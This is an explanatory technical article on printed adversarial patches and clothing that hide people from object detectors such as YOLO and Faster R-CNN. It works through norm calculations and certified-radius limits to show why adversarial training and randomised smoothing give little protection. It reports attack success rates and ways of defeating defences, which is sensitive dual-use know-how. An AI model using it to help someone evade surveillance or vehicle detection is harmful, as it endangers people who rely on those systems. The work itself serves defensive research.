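# Limits of adversarial training and randomised smoothing against physical patches on object detectors

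## Object detectors, physical patches and the two defences

An object detector is a neural network that finds the objects in an image and gives each one a box and a label such as "person" or "car". Driver-assistance systems and video surveillance rely on detectors. A printed pattern can make a detector fail. The two best-known ways of making a neural network resist deliberately altered images are adversarial training and randomised smoothing. Both come from research on a different kind of alteration, which is spread thinly over the whole image and is often too faint for a person to notice.

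Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) give the standard example of a printed patch in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*. They filmed people holding a printed card about 40 cm square in front of their bodies. YOLOv2, a popular detector at the time, drew a box around a person without the card and none around a person holding it. To measure the effect, they digitally pasted the pattern onto people in pedestrian photographs. YOLOv2 then found 26.46% of the people it had found in the untouched photographs. With a patch of random noise in the same place it still found 87.14%, so covering part of the body explains only a little of the loss. They give no count for the printed card, saying only that it works "quite well" if the holder keeps it in the right position. The patch transferred poorly to Faster R-CNN, a detector with a different design.

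Later papers report the missing counts, which are worse for the defender. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) printed patterns on a shirt and trousers and filmed two people turning in a circle. Faster R-CNN missed the wearer in 96% of frames. *VFACamou* (2026) reports that printed textures kept working in outdoor tests against several detectors, including the more recent YOLOv8, as the wearer's pose, angle and distance changed.

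### From candidate boxes to a score

A detector first produces far more candidate boxes than there are objects in the image. YOLOv2 divides the image into cells of 32 by 32 pixels and makes five predictions for each cell. Each prediction contains a position, a width and height, an objectness score (the estimated probability that the box holds any object) and a score for each class. An image of 416 by 416 pixels, a common size in these experiments, yields 13 × 13 cells and 845 candidate boxes. YOLOv2 does this in one pass, whereas two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions that may contain something and then classify each region.

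Non-maximum suppression reduces the number of candidate boxes. As *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar et al., 2020) describes it, the procedure first discards every box whose objectness score is below a threshold. It then moves the highest-scoring remaining box to the output and deletes all boxes that overlap it heavily, since they probably mark the same object. It repeats these two steps until no boxes are left. A person therefore disappears from the output if every candidate box on that person scores below the threshold, even if the detector correctly identifies everything else in the scene.

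Overlap between two boxes is measured by their intersection over union (IoU), which is the area they share divided by the total area they cover together. Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that do not touch have an IoU of 0. Sliding one of two identical boxes sideways by a third of its width is enough to lower the IoU to 0.5.

Average precision at 50, or AP@50, counts a detector's box as correct if its IoU with the true box is at least 0.5, the usual threshold. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects it finds. Accepting only high-scoring boxes generally raises precision and lowers recall. Average precision summarises this trade-off as the area under the curve of precision against recall, which is 100% for a perfect detector.

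On this measure, the 2019 result extends beyond one old model. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran 13 patch attacks against 11 detectors and found that AP@50 for people averaged 30.74% with no defence in place. It ranged from 4.56% for DDETR, a transformer-based detector, to 65.14% for YOLOv7. These were white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the detector completely, so the figures are close to the worst case for an undefended system.

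Physical tests often report an attack success rate instead of average precision. Zhang and colleagues count a frame as a success for the attacker if the detector draws no person box with both confidence and IoU above 0.5. The two measures can't be converted into each other because average precision is calculated across all score thresholds, while a success rate uses one fixed threshold, as an installed camera would.

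### Why detectors are harder to defend than classifiers

Most research on altered images concerns classifiers, which give one label to a whole picture. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) compares ten earlier surveys of defences, published from 2018 to 2023, and only one covers object detection.

In 2020, Chiang and colleagues knew of only one paper on defending detectors, and they offered three explanations for the scarcity. The detection pipeline has several stages and is hard to analyse. Detectors predict continuous coordinates, while many defences work only for classification. Detectors also take far more computation to train. A further difficulty is that a detector's outputs are harder to compare between runs than a classifier's single answer, because the detector may return four boxes on one run and five on the next,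 in a different order.

The compute needed for training has since become less of an obstacle. *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a form of adversarial training for detectors that reuses computations and needs about as much compute as ordinary training. The structural problems remain, and *LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026) names box regression, IoU matching and non-maximum suppression as the reasons formal guarantees are difficult to obtain for detectors.

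### What the attacker wants, and where the attack happens

An attacker can make a detector fail in several ways. A hiding attack removes the box from an object that is present. A mislabelling attack leaves the box but changes the class. A fabrication attack produces a box where there is no object, which could make a car brake unnecessarily. These categories can overlap. The detector classified one of the patterns that Thys and colleagues tried as a teddy bear, and it also failed to detect the person. Most work on people and patches concerns hiding, and good results against hiding attacks are not evidence that a defence works against fabrication.

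Where the attack takes place matters as much. An attacker who can edit the image file can set every pixel to an exact value, but a physical patch has to be printed and photographed, and must still work when light, tilt, distance and focus change. These conditions weaken the attack. When Zheng and colleagues photographed 30 printed patches, average precision rose from 60% to 85% as the distance grew to nine metres, and brighter light also made the attacks less effective. However, a physical patch can be conspicuous, because loud colours on a T-shirt don't arouse suspicion, whereas the edits in the classic digital attack have to be faint.

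Many published figures on "physical" attacks come from tests that fall between the two, in which experimenters paste a printable pattern into photographs and simulate the printing and filming. This takes fewer resources than a real test, and Zheng and colleagues found that defences which do well in such simulations generally also do well in front of a real camera. But Jedi, a filter that finds areas of unusually dense detail and paints over them, came first among nine defences when Zhang and colleagues simulated one set of clothes, and fifth when they had the clothes made and filmed them.

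### Two defences and two kinds of assurance

In adversarial training, an algorithm repeatedly computes image alterations that raise the model's error, and the model learns from the altered images with their correct labels. NIST (2025), the United States standards institute, counts this among the most promising directions against such attacks and notes that it lowers accuracy. *AdROD* (2026) points out that the finished detector runs as fast as before, but it can overfit to the kinds of attack used in training. For detectors, the result usually depends on a particular attack objective and perturbation budget, which is the limit on how much the attacker may change. Li and colleagues give 4/255 as a typical budget, which means that no colour value in the image may change by more than about 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1.

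Randomised smoothing changes how a model is run without changing the model itself. The system makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and takes the majority answer or, for numbers such as box coordinates, the median. A faint alteration to the image barely changes the mix of noisy copies, so its effect on the result is limited, and a theorem gives a radius within which the answer provably holds. Chiang and colleagues built the first smoothed detector this way. It needed 2,000 runs per image, and they certified it for a radius of 0.36 in the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of all squared changes. Changing one colour value of one pixel by 0.36 is enough to reach that limit. They left patch attacks to future work.

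The two methods also provide different kinds of robustness. Adversarial training provides empirical robustness, which is performance under the attacks that have been tried. A stronger attack can only lower that figure, and NIST describes a history of more powerful attacks breaking published defences. The remedy is to test with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. Zhang and colleagues show how much a test without them can overstate robustness. They took a detector adversarially trained at the 4/255 budget and tested it on video of people wearing adversarial clothes. Clothes designed for the undefended model hid the wearer in 5.47% of frames, while clothes designed against the trained detector did so in 76.56%.

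A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a stated budget changes the output. With randomised smoothing, the proof holds with a stated high probability, because the vote is taken over a sample of noisy copies of the input. Certificates are attractive mainly because defenders do not have to guess the attack in advance. However, a certificate gives no information about whether the detector will withstand a patch that exceeds the budget.

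### The argument

The case against relying on either method where printed patches are a threat has four premises:

1. A physical patch lies far outside the perturbation budgets that the two methods usually assume.
2. Randomised smoothing cannot be scaled up to reach patches and still leave a usable detector.
3. Adversarial training on whole-image perturbations cannot be scaled up to reach them either.
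4. Robustness to small perturbations does not carry over to patches.

A detector that must withstand patches arguably needs a defence designed for them. Such a defence assumes that an attacker is limited in the area, shape or number of regions they can alter, but can set the pixels inside those regions to any value.

The first premise looks safe, because a colour value inside a patch can move across the whole range from 0 to 1, about 64 times the change usually allowed in training. The next two premises claim that something cannot be done. Failed attempts alone would not establish that, so each premise needs a reason why scaling fails. For training, Li and colleagues offer a hint from a related case. When they doubled the size of the unrestricted patches used in training, the detector became markedly less robust. They guess, plausibly, that the model lacks the capacity to cope and that a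 large patch obscures the object the model is supposed to learn.

Premise four is the weakest as it stands. Li and colleagues warn that training on small perturbations may do poorly against physical attacks because it assumes a different attacker, but they then report that it does help against patches. The 5.47% that Zhang and colleagues measured is consistent with that result. This protection would be useful to a defender who faces only people wearing a pattern copied from elsewhere, but most of it disappears against an attacker who has studied the defended model. The premise should therefore be reworded to state that some robustness carries over, but too little of it survives an adaptive attack.

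The conclusion that a defence should be defined for patches can still hold after that correction, but it doesn't mean that the existing patch defences work. Zhang and colleagues also made a single set of clothes to defeat several defences at once and tested it against nine, most of them designed for patches. The clothes hid the wearer in at least 64.84% of frames against every defence. That lowest rate was against the adversarially trained detector, whose training had included no patches.

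## How large a physical patch is as a perturbation

Whether a physical patch lies far outside the usual budgets depends on how the size of a perturbation is measured, most commonly by the ℓ∞ norm or the ℓ2 norm. For example, suppose a grey image has four pixels with brightness values 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9, where 0 is black and 1 is white. One attacker darkens a single pixel from 0.5 to 0.1. Another darkens all four pixels by 0.2.

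The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one value, so it is 0.4 for the single dark pixel and 0.2 for the overall darkening. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, the overall darkening is within the budget and the single pixel exceeds it. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. It is √(0.4²) = 0.4 for the single pixel and √(4 × 0.2²) = 0.4 for the overall darkening, so the two attacks are equally large in this norm.

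A colour image has three values for each pixel (red, green and blue), so an image of 416 by 416 pixels has 519,168 values. With that many values, the two norms can differ greatly.

### The size of a patch

Suppose that a patch covers a share *a* of an image with *n* colour values, and that *m* is the mean squared change inside the patch. Nothing changes outside the patch, so those values add nothing to the sum. The patch contains *a* × *n* values, each of which contributes *m* on average. Hence:

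ℓ2 size of a patch = √(*a* × *n* × *m*)

The square root of *m* is the root-mean-square change, which depends on the pattern and what it covers. A pure black-and-white pattern over mid-grey clothing changes every value by exactly 0.5. If the patch and the clothing both have random colour values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the root-mean-square change is 0.41. So 0.5 is a reasonable round number for a loud pattern, and a somewhat lower figure would barely change the comparisons that follow.

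A patch that covers 1% of a 416 by 416 image is a square about 42 pixels wide. If the root-mean-square change is 0.5, the patch's ℓ2 size is √(0.01 × 519,168 × 0.25), or about 36. The radius of 0.36 that Chiang and colleagues certified for a detector is 100 times smaller. To fit a patch of this area inside that radius, an attacker would have to keep the root-mean-square change to 0.005, which is little more than one step on the 256-step scale of an ordinary image file. Even a one-pixel patch can exceed the radius, because turning a black pixel white changes three values by 1 each, which gives an ℓ2 size of √3, or about 1.73.

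The ℓ∞ norm of a patch does not depend on its area. A change from black to white is about 32 times the 8/255 budget common in adversarial training, and a change of 0.5 is about 16 times that budget.

However, a small patch can have the same total size as the perturbations used in adversarial training. Changing every colour value of the same image by the full 8/255 budget produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 size of 22.6, the same as a loud patch covering 0.4% of the image. A model trained at that budget has therefore been exposed to perturbations with the total size of a small patch, but none that concentrate the change in a few pixels. This kind of training falls short mainly because it lacks such concentrated perturbations, whereas the certified radius of 0.36 is too small to cover even the patch's total size.

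A square patch with a root-mean-square change of 0.5 has an ℓ2 size of 0.87 times its width in pixels, regardless of image size. Doubling the camera's resolution in each dimension therefore doubles the ℓ2 size of the same printed patch.

### Patches in published attacks

Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, tested defences against patterned eyeglass frames that mislead face recognition and cover 6.5% of the pixels. They also tested stickers on stop signs, and they note that an attacker who wants to avoid suspicion can cover only a small part of the sign, because stickers pass for vandalism in a way that a poster over the whole sign does not.

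*Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent figures for detectors. An attack counted as successful only if the detector's confidence in its top class fell by at least 0.25 and ended at 0.10 or lower. The median patch covered 8.32% of the image against both YOLOv5 and YOLOS, a transformer-based detector, but only 0.92% against Faster R-CNN. The attack succeeded on 77.5% of images for YOLOv5, 59.1% for YOLOS and 89.7% for Faster R-CNN. These patches were pasted into image files, and printed patches were tested only in a small pilot with bottles in four conditions.

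Larger patches work better. MohajerAnsari and colleagues' attack on YOLOv5 succeeded on 48.2% of images when the patch covered 3.70% of the image, and on 71.1% when it covered 14.79%.

Papers on printed patches often give the size in centimetres. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (Yan, Hu and colleagues, 2026), people wore a 24 cm square patch while 0.5 to 1.5 metres from the camera. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) describes a test with a sheet of A4 paper on a pedestrian's chest, filmed from a vehicle.

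Converting centimetres into a share of the image requires an assumption about the camera. The table assumes an image of 416 by 416 pixels and a field of view of 60 degrees in both directions, which covers about 12 square metres at a distance of three metres. All the ℓ2 sizes, including the one for the eyeglass frames, assume the same image size and a root-mean-square change of 0.5.

| Attack | Source | Share of image | Basis for the share | ℓ2 size |
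|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyeglass frames | Wu and colleagues, 2019 | 6.5% | Reported | 92 |
| Stickers on a stop sign | Wu and colleagues, 2019 | 0.08% | Assumes stickers on a tenth of a sign 40 pixels wide | 10 |
| Shirt and trousers | Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | 4.2% | Assumes half a square metre of visible cloth at 3 m | 74 |
| A4 sheet on the chest | *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, 2025 | 0.5% | Calculated for 3 m | 26 |
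| Patch 24 cm square, worn | Yan and colleagues, 2026 | 0.5% | Calculated for 3 m | 25 |
| Pasted patch, YOLOv5 and YOLOS | MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026 | 8.32% | Reported median | 104 |
| Pasted patch, Faster R-CNN | MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026 | 0.92% | Reported median | 35 |

Different assumptions would change the values in the calculated rows by a factor of two or three. At the distances Yan and colleagues used, for example, the same camera would give their patch an ℓ2 size between 50 and 150. But even the smallest entry, the road-sign stickers, has an ℓ2 size 28 times the certified radius of 0.36.

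Patch size also affects defences that are not based on norms. Zhang and colleagues set the edge of a patch as a multiple of the diagonal of the person's box and varied the multiple. They tested FNC, a defence designed without regard to patch size, on Faster R-CNN. Once the edge reached 1.5 times its reference length, the defended detector did no better than the undefended one against a patch designed with the defence in mind. Robustness measured at one patch size may therefore be a poor guide to robustness at the next size up.

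### A ceiling on any norm-ball guarantee

The definition of a certificate limits the radius that any method can certify, so better methods may never raise it from 0.36 to 36.

*Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) defines a certificate of radius R around an image as a guarantee that the model gives the same answer for every image within distance R. Suppose two images A and B, a distance *d* apart, need different answers, and a model answers both correctly with certified radii R(A) and R(B). Every blend of A and B is a valid image on the straight line between them. If R(A) + R(B) were greater than *d*, some blend would lie within both radii, and the model would have to give it two different answers, which is impossible. R(A) + R(B) therefore cannot exceed *d*.

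This argument holds for any model design and any method of proof. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) describes certificates as conservative lower bounds on a model's true robustness radius, so a tighter proof can often raise the certified figure. But the true radii have the same upper limit, and some models reach it. If the boundary between two answers is flat, each image's true radius is its distance from the boundary, and the radii of two images directly opposite each other add up to exactly *d*.

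For a detector, the natural pair of images is a street with a person in it and the same street without the person. Suppose the person fills a box of 40 by 100 pixels and differs from the background by a root-mean-square contrast of 0.3. Painting the background over the box changes 12,000 colour values, which gives an ℓ2 size of √(12,000 × 0.09), or about 33. The two certified radii therefore cannot add up to more than 33, and an even split would leave 16.5 for each image.

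The patch covering 1% of the image had an ℓ2 norm of 36. A certificate large enough to cover it would also cover the same image with the person removed, so the detector would have to report a person in an empty street. No detector can both satisfy such a certificate and be correct about the empty street.

The ceiling is less decisive for smaller patches. A patch that covers a tenth of the person's box has an ℓ2 size of about 17. In principle, a detector could have a radius of 17 around the image with the person, as long as the radius around the empty street was no more than 16. The geometry alone therefore permits a certificate for that patch, and ruling one out would require an argument about what a given method can achieve.

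These comparisons hold at any resolution, because the ℓ2 sizes of the patch and the person grow in proportion. If the person's contrast is 0.3 and the patch changes pixels by 0.5, a patch that covers 36% of the person's box is as large a perturbation as removing the person. A patch that covers 9% is half as large. A patterned shirt and trousers probably cover more than 36%. Removing the person takes a larger perturbation when they stand out more sharply from the background, and a smaller one when they wear dark clothes at night.

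The ceiling rules out much more in the ℓ∞ norm. Every colour value lies between 0 and 1, so an attacker who may change each value by up to 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey. A model with a certified ℓ∞ radius of 0.5 around every image would therefore have to give every image the same answer as plain grey. Covering a patch that may take any colour would require a radius of up to 1.

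### Models that do not respond to real changes

A developer can still train a model for a budget that is too large, and can sometimes even certify it, but the model will then keep its answer when the correct answer has changed. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) calls an image that exploits this fault an invariance-based adversarial example. The extreme case is a model that gives the same answer to every image. It is useless, yet perfectly robust by the usual definition, because no perturbation can change its output.

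Jacobsen and colleagues use a natural photograph to show how badly the ℓ2 norm matches what people see. They altered a photograph labelled "tennis ball" in two ways. A nearly invisible perturbation had an ℓ2 size of 24.3, while removing the ball, which left a strawberry as the main object, had an ℓ2 size of only 23.2. A model that is robust to every perturbation up to size 24.3 must therefore still answer "tennis ball" for the picture with no ball in it. They admit that the case is ambiguous, because the original photograph contained both objects.

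Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) give cleaner examples in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple using a change of ℓ2 size 19, and a hermit crab with a strawberry using one of size 22. They point out that the problem must arise in any set of images that contains small objects, since a small ℓ2 change can cover a small object. Most scenes in which people use detectors contain small objects.

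The ℓ∞ norm has the same weakness at budgets not far above those in common use. Tramèr and colleagues cite a perturbation of 16/255, twice the common training budget, that can make a cat look like the print on a shower curtain. A random perturbation of the same size means nothing to a viewer, but any ℓ∞ budget that allows one also allows the other.

To measure how often this fault occurs in existing models, Tramèr and colleagues used MNIST, a dataset of small images of handwritten digits, because it was then the only vision dataset on which anyone had achieved strong robustness. They altered digits within a fixed ℓ∞ budget, trying to make people read a different digit, and asked 40 people to label the results. One of the models was proven to keep at least 87% accuracy on the test digits under any ℓ∞ perturbation up to 0.4.

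On 100 digits altered within that budget, the certified model gave the original label 96% of the time. But people read many of the altered digits differently, and the model agreed with them on only 63%. On 50 digits that one of the researchers altered by hand, it agreed with people on 12%. The proof was correct, but a budget of 0.4 is large enough to turn one digit into another, so guaranteeing that the label stays the same meant guaranteeing some wrong answers.

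It is harder to show that robust training makes a model worse in this respect than ordinary training does. Tramèr and colleagues tested models on digits that had been altered within a budget of 0.3 and that people now labelled differently. An undefended model agreed with people's new labels on 33% of these digits, and a model adversarially trained at 0.3 agreed on none. This comparison is weak evidence, because it uses only a minority of the 100 altered digits and because the undefended model in the earlier experiment by Jacobsen and colleagues also agreed with people on none. The trend across training budgets is better evidence. As the budget rose from 0 to 0.4, the trained models became more robust in the usual sense but agreed with people less often on the altered digits.

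Ordinary accuracy tests do not expose the fault, since all of these models scored 99% on unaltered digits. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to the dataset, in which every digit is centred and cleaned. In MNIST, for example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 and survives a perturbation of 0.4, although people do not recognise an 8 that way. Tramèr and colleagues added small rotations and shifts to the training images to discourage such shortcuts. This helped, but models trained for large perturbations still did worse than an undefended one.

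Jacobsen and colleagues describe an even simpler shortcut. On MNIST, a model that first turns every pixel black or white at a threshold of 0.5 withstands almost any ℓ∞ perturbation below 0.5, because nearly all the original pixels are close to 0 or 1. But two images that a person reads as different digits can become identical after this step, so the model can't tell them apart.

Neither group tested a detector, and a handwritten digit is much simpler than a street scene. Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that the trade-off was not yet visible on natural images only because nobody could train models robust enough to show it. The ceiling implies that a detector made robust over a large enough radius would give the same output whether or not a person had stepped into the road, but the experiments do not show how often this would happen.

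Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a measure of distance that always agrees with human judgement is as hard as solving the recognition task itself. With such a measure, one could label any new image correctly by finding the nearest image whose label is known.

### Printing, distance and light

The formula assumes the attacker can set every pixel in the patch to any value, but an attacker who prints the patch doesn't have that control. If printing and filming shrank the perturbation enough, a patch might fit inside a norm ball after all.

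Printing narrows the range of colours. Suppose the darkest value a camera records from the print is 0.2 and the brightest is 0.8. The largest change within that range is 0.6, still 19 times the 8/255 budget. If the root-mean-square change fell from 0.5 to 0.3, the patch covering 1% of the image would have an ℓ2 size of 22, or 60 times the certified radius.

Distance has a larger effect. A patch twice as far away is half as wide in the image, so its ℓ2 size also halves. But to bring the size from 36 down to 0.36, the attacker would have to stand 100 times as far away, where the patch would be less than half a pixel wide and the person wearing it would be too small to detect. Dimming the light until all the brightness values halve also halves the perturbation, but it halves the contrast between the person and the background too. At any distance or brightness, a patch covering 36% of the person's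 box is as large a perturbation as removing the person.

Blur can destroy a patch's pattern without shrinking the patch. Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* that when a patch appears smaller in the image, neighbouring colours mix and fine patterns fade. In the limit, the camera would record a plain grey square. If the square has a brightness of 0.5 and the shirt behind it 0.2, every pixel value in the square has still changed by 0.3. For a patch covering 1% of the image, the ℓ2 size of that change is still 60 times the certified radius, even though the patch may have lost all its effect on the detector.

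Physical conditions therefore help the defender by reducing the number of patterns that work, which a norm does not measure. Thys and colleagues' random-noise patch already showed how much the pattern matters, and newer tests show the same. Bagley and colleagues counted YOLOv2's output on untouched photographs as 100% average precision, and measured 92% with random noise and 16% with their strongest patch. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that YOLOv5's mean average precision over all object classes was between 54% and 60% with plain white, plain grey or random patches, and 24% with an optimised one.

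The A4 test gives the same result with real paper. The detector found the pedestrian with a confidence above 0.9 when the sheet was blank, and missed the pedestrian completely when the sheet carried the adversarial pattern. On dark clothes, a blank white sheet may well be a larger perturbation than the patterned one. A change of shirt is also a very large perturbation, and detectors routinely handle it.

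A perturbation outside the norm ball does not necessarily fool the detector, but some patterns still work in front of a real camera. When Bagley and colleagues displayed their patches on a screen in front of life-sized cardboard figures, the effect generally weakened as the distance increased from two to nine metres, but it recovered suddenly at some distances.

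## What randomised smoothing can certify, and why the radius stays small

For a street scene with one person, the certified ℓ2 radius can be at most about 16, yet Chiang and colleagues certified only 0.36 for their smoothed detector. The gap comes from the smoothing method, and the reasons are easiest to see in a smoothed classifier, which takes a majority vote rather than a median.

### The smoothing theorem

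*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the guarantee that later work still uses. The method takes any ordinary classifier, called the base classifier, and adds Gaussian noise to the image, drawing a separate random number for each colour value from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier returns the class that the base classifier gives most often across all possible noisy copies.

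Let *p* be a lower bound on the share of noisy copies that receive the winning class. If *p* is more than one half, the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every image within an ℓ2 distance of

R = σΦ⁻¹(*p*)

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1 and Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2. The radius therefore grows with the noise strength and with how one-sided the vote is.

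Suppose σ is 0.5 and the base classifier classifies 90,000 of 100,000 noisy copies as "car". A standard statistical bound puts the true share at 0.897 or more with 99.9% confidence. Φ⁻¹(0.897) is about 1.26, so R is 0.5 × 1.26, or 0.63. With 99,000 votes for "car" the radius would be 1.15, and with all 100,000 it would be 1.91. Turning one black pixel white is a perturbation of size 1.73, so even a unanimous vote at this noise level certifies robustness to little more than a one-pixel change.

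The noisy copies form a cloud of points around the original image, and an attacker who adds a perturbation of ℓ2 size *s* moves the whole cloud by *s*. The defender knows what share of the original cloud receives the answer "car", but not where in the cloud the other answers lie. In the worst case, they all lie on the side the attacker moves the cloud towards. Cohen and colleagues prove the theorem using the Neyman-Pearson lemma from hypothesis testing, which shows that the worst possible base classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's move, at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(*p*) from the original image. "Car" keeps its majority until the centre of the cloud crosses that boundary.

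In the example, the boundary is 0.63 away. A perturbation of size 0.5 could at worst cut the share of votes for "car" from 90% to 60%, and one of size 0.7 could cut it to 45% and change the answer. The loud patch covering 1% of a 416 by 416 image has size 36, which is 72 standard deviations when σ is 0.5. The clouds around the patched and unpatched images therefore barely overlap, so votes from one provide practically no information about votes from the other.

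R is the largest radius that can be certified from the vote shares alone. For any perturbation larger than R, Cohen and colleagues construct a base classifier that produces the same vote shares but whose smoothed prediction changes. Certifying a larger radius would require more information about the base classifier, and the method is appealing because it works for any network without that information.

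However, a particular model can be much more robust than its certificate shows. Cohen and colleagues also construct a smoothed classifier that gives the same answer for every image, although the theorem certifies only a tiny radius at one of them.

### Unanimous votes are not enough

Nobody can calculate a class's exact share of a neural network's votes, so the defender has to estimate it from a sample. Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class and another 100,000 to estimate its share. They accept a 0.1% risk that the resulting radius is too large.

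This sampling limits the radius even if every copy receives the same answer. If the true share is *p*, all *n* copies agree with probability *pⁿ*. The lower bound on the share is the value of *p* for which *pⁿ* = 0.001. For 100,000 copies, this bound is 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.81σ. Cohen and colleagues round this to 4σ.

The table shows how slowly the cap rises with more copies at the same 99.9% confidence. The times are based on the 110 seconds that Cohen and colleagues needed on a 2018 graphics card for one image from ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes.

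| Noisy copies | Largest possible radius | σ needed for a radius of 36 | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 14.6 | 1 second |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 11.3 | 11 seconds |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 9.5 | 110 seconds |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ | 8.3 | 18 minutes |
| 10,000,000 | 4.83σ | 7.5 | 3 hours |

Faster hardware would not remove the cap on the radius, because with σ at 1 the same formula requires about 10²⁸⁴ noisy copies, all receiving the same prediction, to certify a radius of 36. A defender who wants a radius large enough to cover a patch therefore has to add much stronger noise.

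A system that gives only an answer, without a radius, can use far fewer copies. With 100 copies per image, Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifier took 0.15 seconds and was right on 65% of ImageNet images. It abstained on 12% because the vote was too close to call with confidence, but on only 1% with 10,000 copies. An attacker can also exploit abstention, because a perturbation just inside the certified radius can make the vote so close that the system usually gives no answer, even though it almost never gives a wrong one.

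### What the noise does to accuracy

With 100,000 copies, a radius of 36 requires a σ of about 9.5. The typical noise on each colour value would then be more than nine times the difference between black and white. The published ImageNet results use far weaker noise, which already reduces accuracy.

The base classifier has to recognise noisy images, which look very different from ordinary photographs, so Cohen and colleagues added noise to the training images. A newer approach puts a denoiser, a network that removes noise, in front of a classifier trained on ordinary photographs. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports results for a version that Carlini and colleagues published in 2023, which uses a denoiser with 552 million parameters and a classifier with 305 million.

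The table gives the certified accuracy at each radius, which is the percentage of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly and certifies for at least that radius.

| Base classifier | σ | Clean accuracy | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on noisy images, 2019 | 0.25 | 67 | 49 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained on noisy images, 2019 | 0.50 | 57 | 46 | 37 | 29 | 0 |
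| Trained on noisy images, 2019 | 1.00 | 44 | 38 | 33 | 26 | 19 |
| Denoiser and classifier, 2023 | 0.50 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0 |
| Denoiser and classifier, 2023 | 1.00 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |

The sampling cap causes the zeros. At σ = 0.5, a system that samples at most 100,000 copies cannot certify a radius of 2.0, even if it classifies every copy correctly. Doubling σ makes that radius possible, but it lowers clean accuracy by 18 percentage points for the newer system and 13 for the older one.

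Better networks have raised accuracy much more than the radius. At σ = 0.5, clean accuracy rose from 57% to 74.4% and certified accuracy at radius 1.0 rose from 37% to 52.4%. At radius 2.0, the best certified accuracy rose only from 19% to 24%. The comparison is rough because the two systems differ in size and in the number of noisy copies, but any system that votes over Gaussian noise has the same cap on its radius at a given σ. Cohen and colleagues' results extend to a radius of 3.0, where certified accuracy was 12%.

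These classifiers work on images of 224 by 224 pixels. A loud patch covering 1% of such an image has an ℓ2 size of 19.4, nearly ten times the radius of 2.0 that the newer system certified for a quarter of the images. To stay within that radius, a loud patch can be only just over two pixels wide.

Falling accuracy may partly reflect the weaknesses of today's networks, because the noise could leave enough information for a better one. For example, the street scene with a person and the same scene without the person were 33 apart in ℓ2 distance. A base classifier built to distinguish just these two images could compare each noisy copy with both and choose the closer one. At σ = 4.3 it would choose correctly about 99.99% of the time, because the faint evidence from 12,000 colour values adds up. Smoothing this classifier would certify a radius of about 16.5 for each image, the most the ceiling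 allows.

But that classifier needs exact copies of both images in advance. A real detector must detect new people in any pose and against any background, and much of the fine detail it relies on disappears at far lower noise levels. Better denoisers may well recover some of the loss, but they cannot raise the upper limit on the certified radius.

### Why high dimension matters in some norms but not in ℓ2

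Certificates in the ℓ∞ norm also shrink as the number of colour values, *d*, increases. Changing every value by ε produces a perturbation of ℓ2 size ε√*d*, so an ℓ2 certificate of radius R covers an ℓ∞ budget of only R/√*d*.

For a 416 by 416 pixel image, √*d* is about 721, so the detector's certified ℓ2 radius of 0.36 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of 0.36/721, or about 0.0005. This is about 0.13 of one grey level on the 0 to 255 scale. An ordinary image file can't record a change smaller than one level, so the ℓ∞ guarantee doesn't cover any altered file. An attacker who raised every value by one level would produce an ℓ2 perturbation of 2.8, nearly eight times the certified radius.

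Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise might give good guarantees in other norms. Two papers from 2020 largely rule this out for ℓp norms with *p* greater than 2, including ℓ∞. The ℓp norm is the *p*th root of the sum of the sizes of the changes, each raised to the power *p*. (This *p* is unrelated to the share of votes.) As *p* increases, the largest changes count for more, and ℓ∞ is the limit.

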